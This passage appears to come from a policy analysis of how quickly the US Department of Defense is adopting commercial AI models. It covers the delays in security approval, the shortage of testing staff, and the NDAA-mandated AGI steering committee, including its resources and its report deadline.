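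The 30-day aim is a big change from the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026). Some of the plan has moved quickly. By June, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's service that gives staff access to commercial models (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). That is about half of the three million Hegseth wanted it to reach. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February.

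Delivery has been slower where approval is harder. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed its July deadline for showing the first results of its priority AI projects. A single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey, no Pentagon decision-maker reported one that took less than six. The version under review is often obsolete before it is approved. If an 18-month review of the first GPT-5 had started on release day, OpenAI would have shut the model down before the review finished, and the government could then use it only if it had arranged to keep its own copy.

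Kane and Chaudhry want faster provisional security approvals but separate tests of whether each model does its job. The department is short of staff for this testing. Hegseth cut the staff of its main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). If a new model arrives every few months and the department can't test each one before the next arrives, it has to use an older model or an untested one.

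*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, gave the department until 1 April 2026 to set up a separate committee to plan for AGI. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must work out a policy for adopting and controlling systems that approach or reach AGI, study how such systems might develop and what rivals might do with them, and analyse their effects on American operations, training and resources. The law doesn't directly require an estimate of which existing systems AGI would displace, although the work on operations and resources comes close. Without that estimate, the department couldn't use even an excellent forecast of AGI's arrival to decide what to buy.

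The committee may not have the means to do all this. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months. As of 30 June, they had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

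The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The president's next budget request is due the following day, so officials will have made most of their spending choices by the time Congress reads the report. The committee could still influence those choices before then, because the department's chief financial officer is a member.
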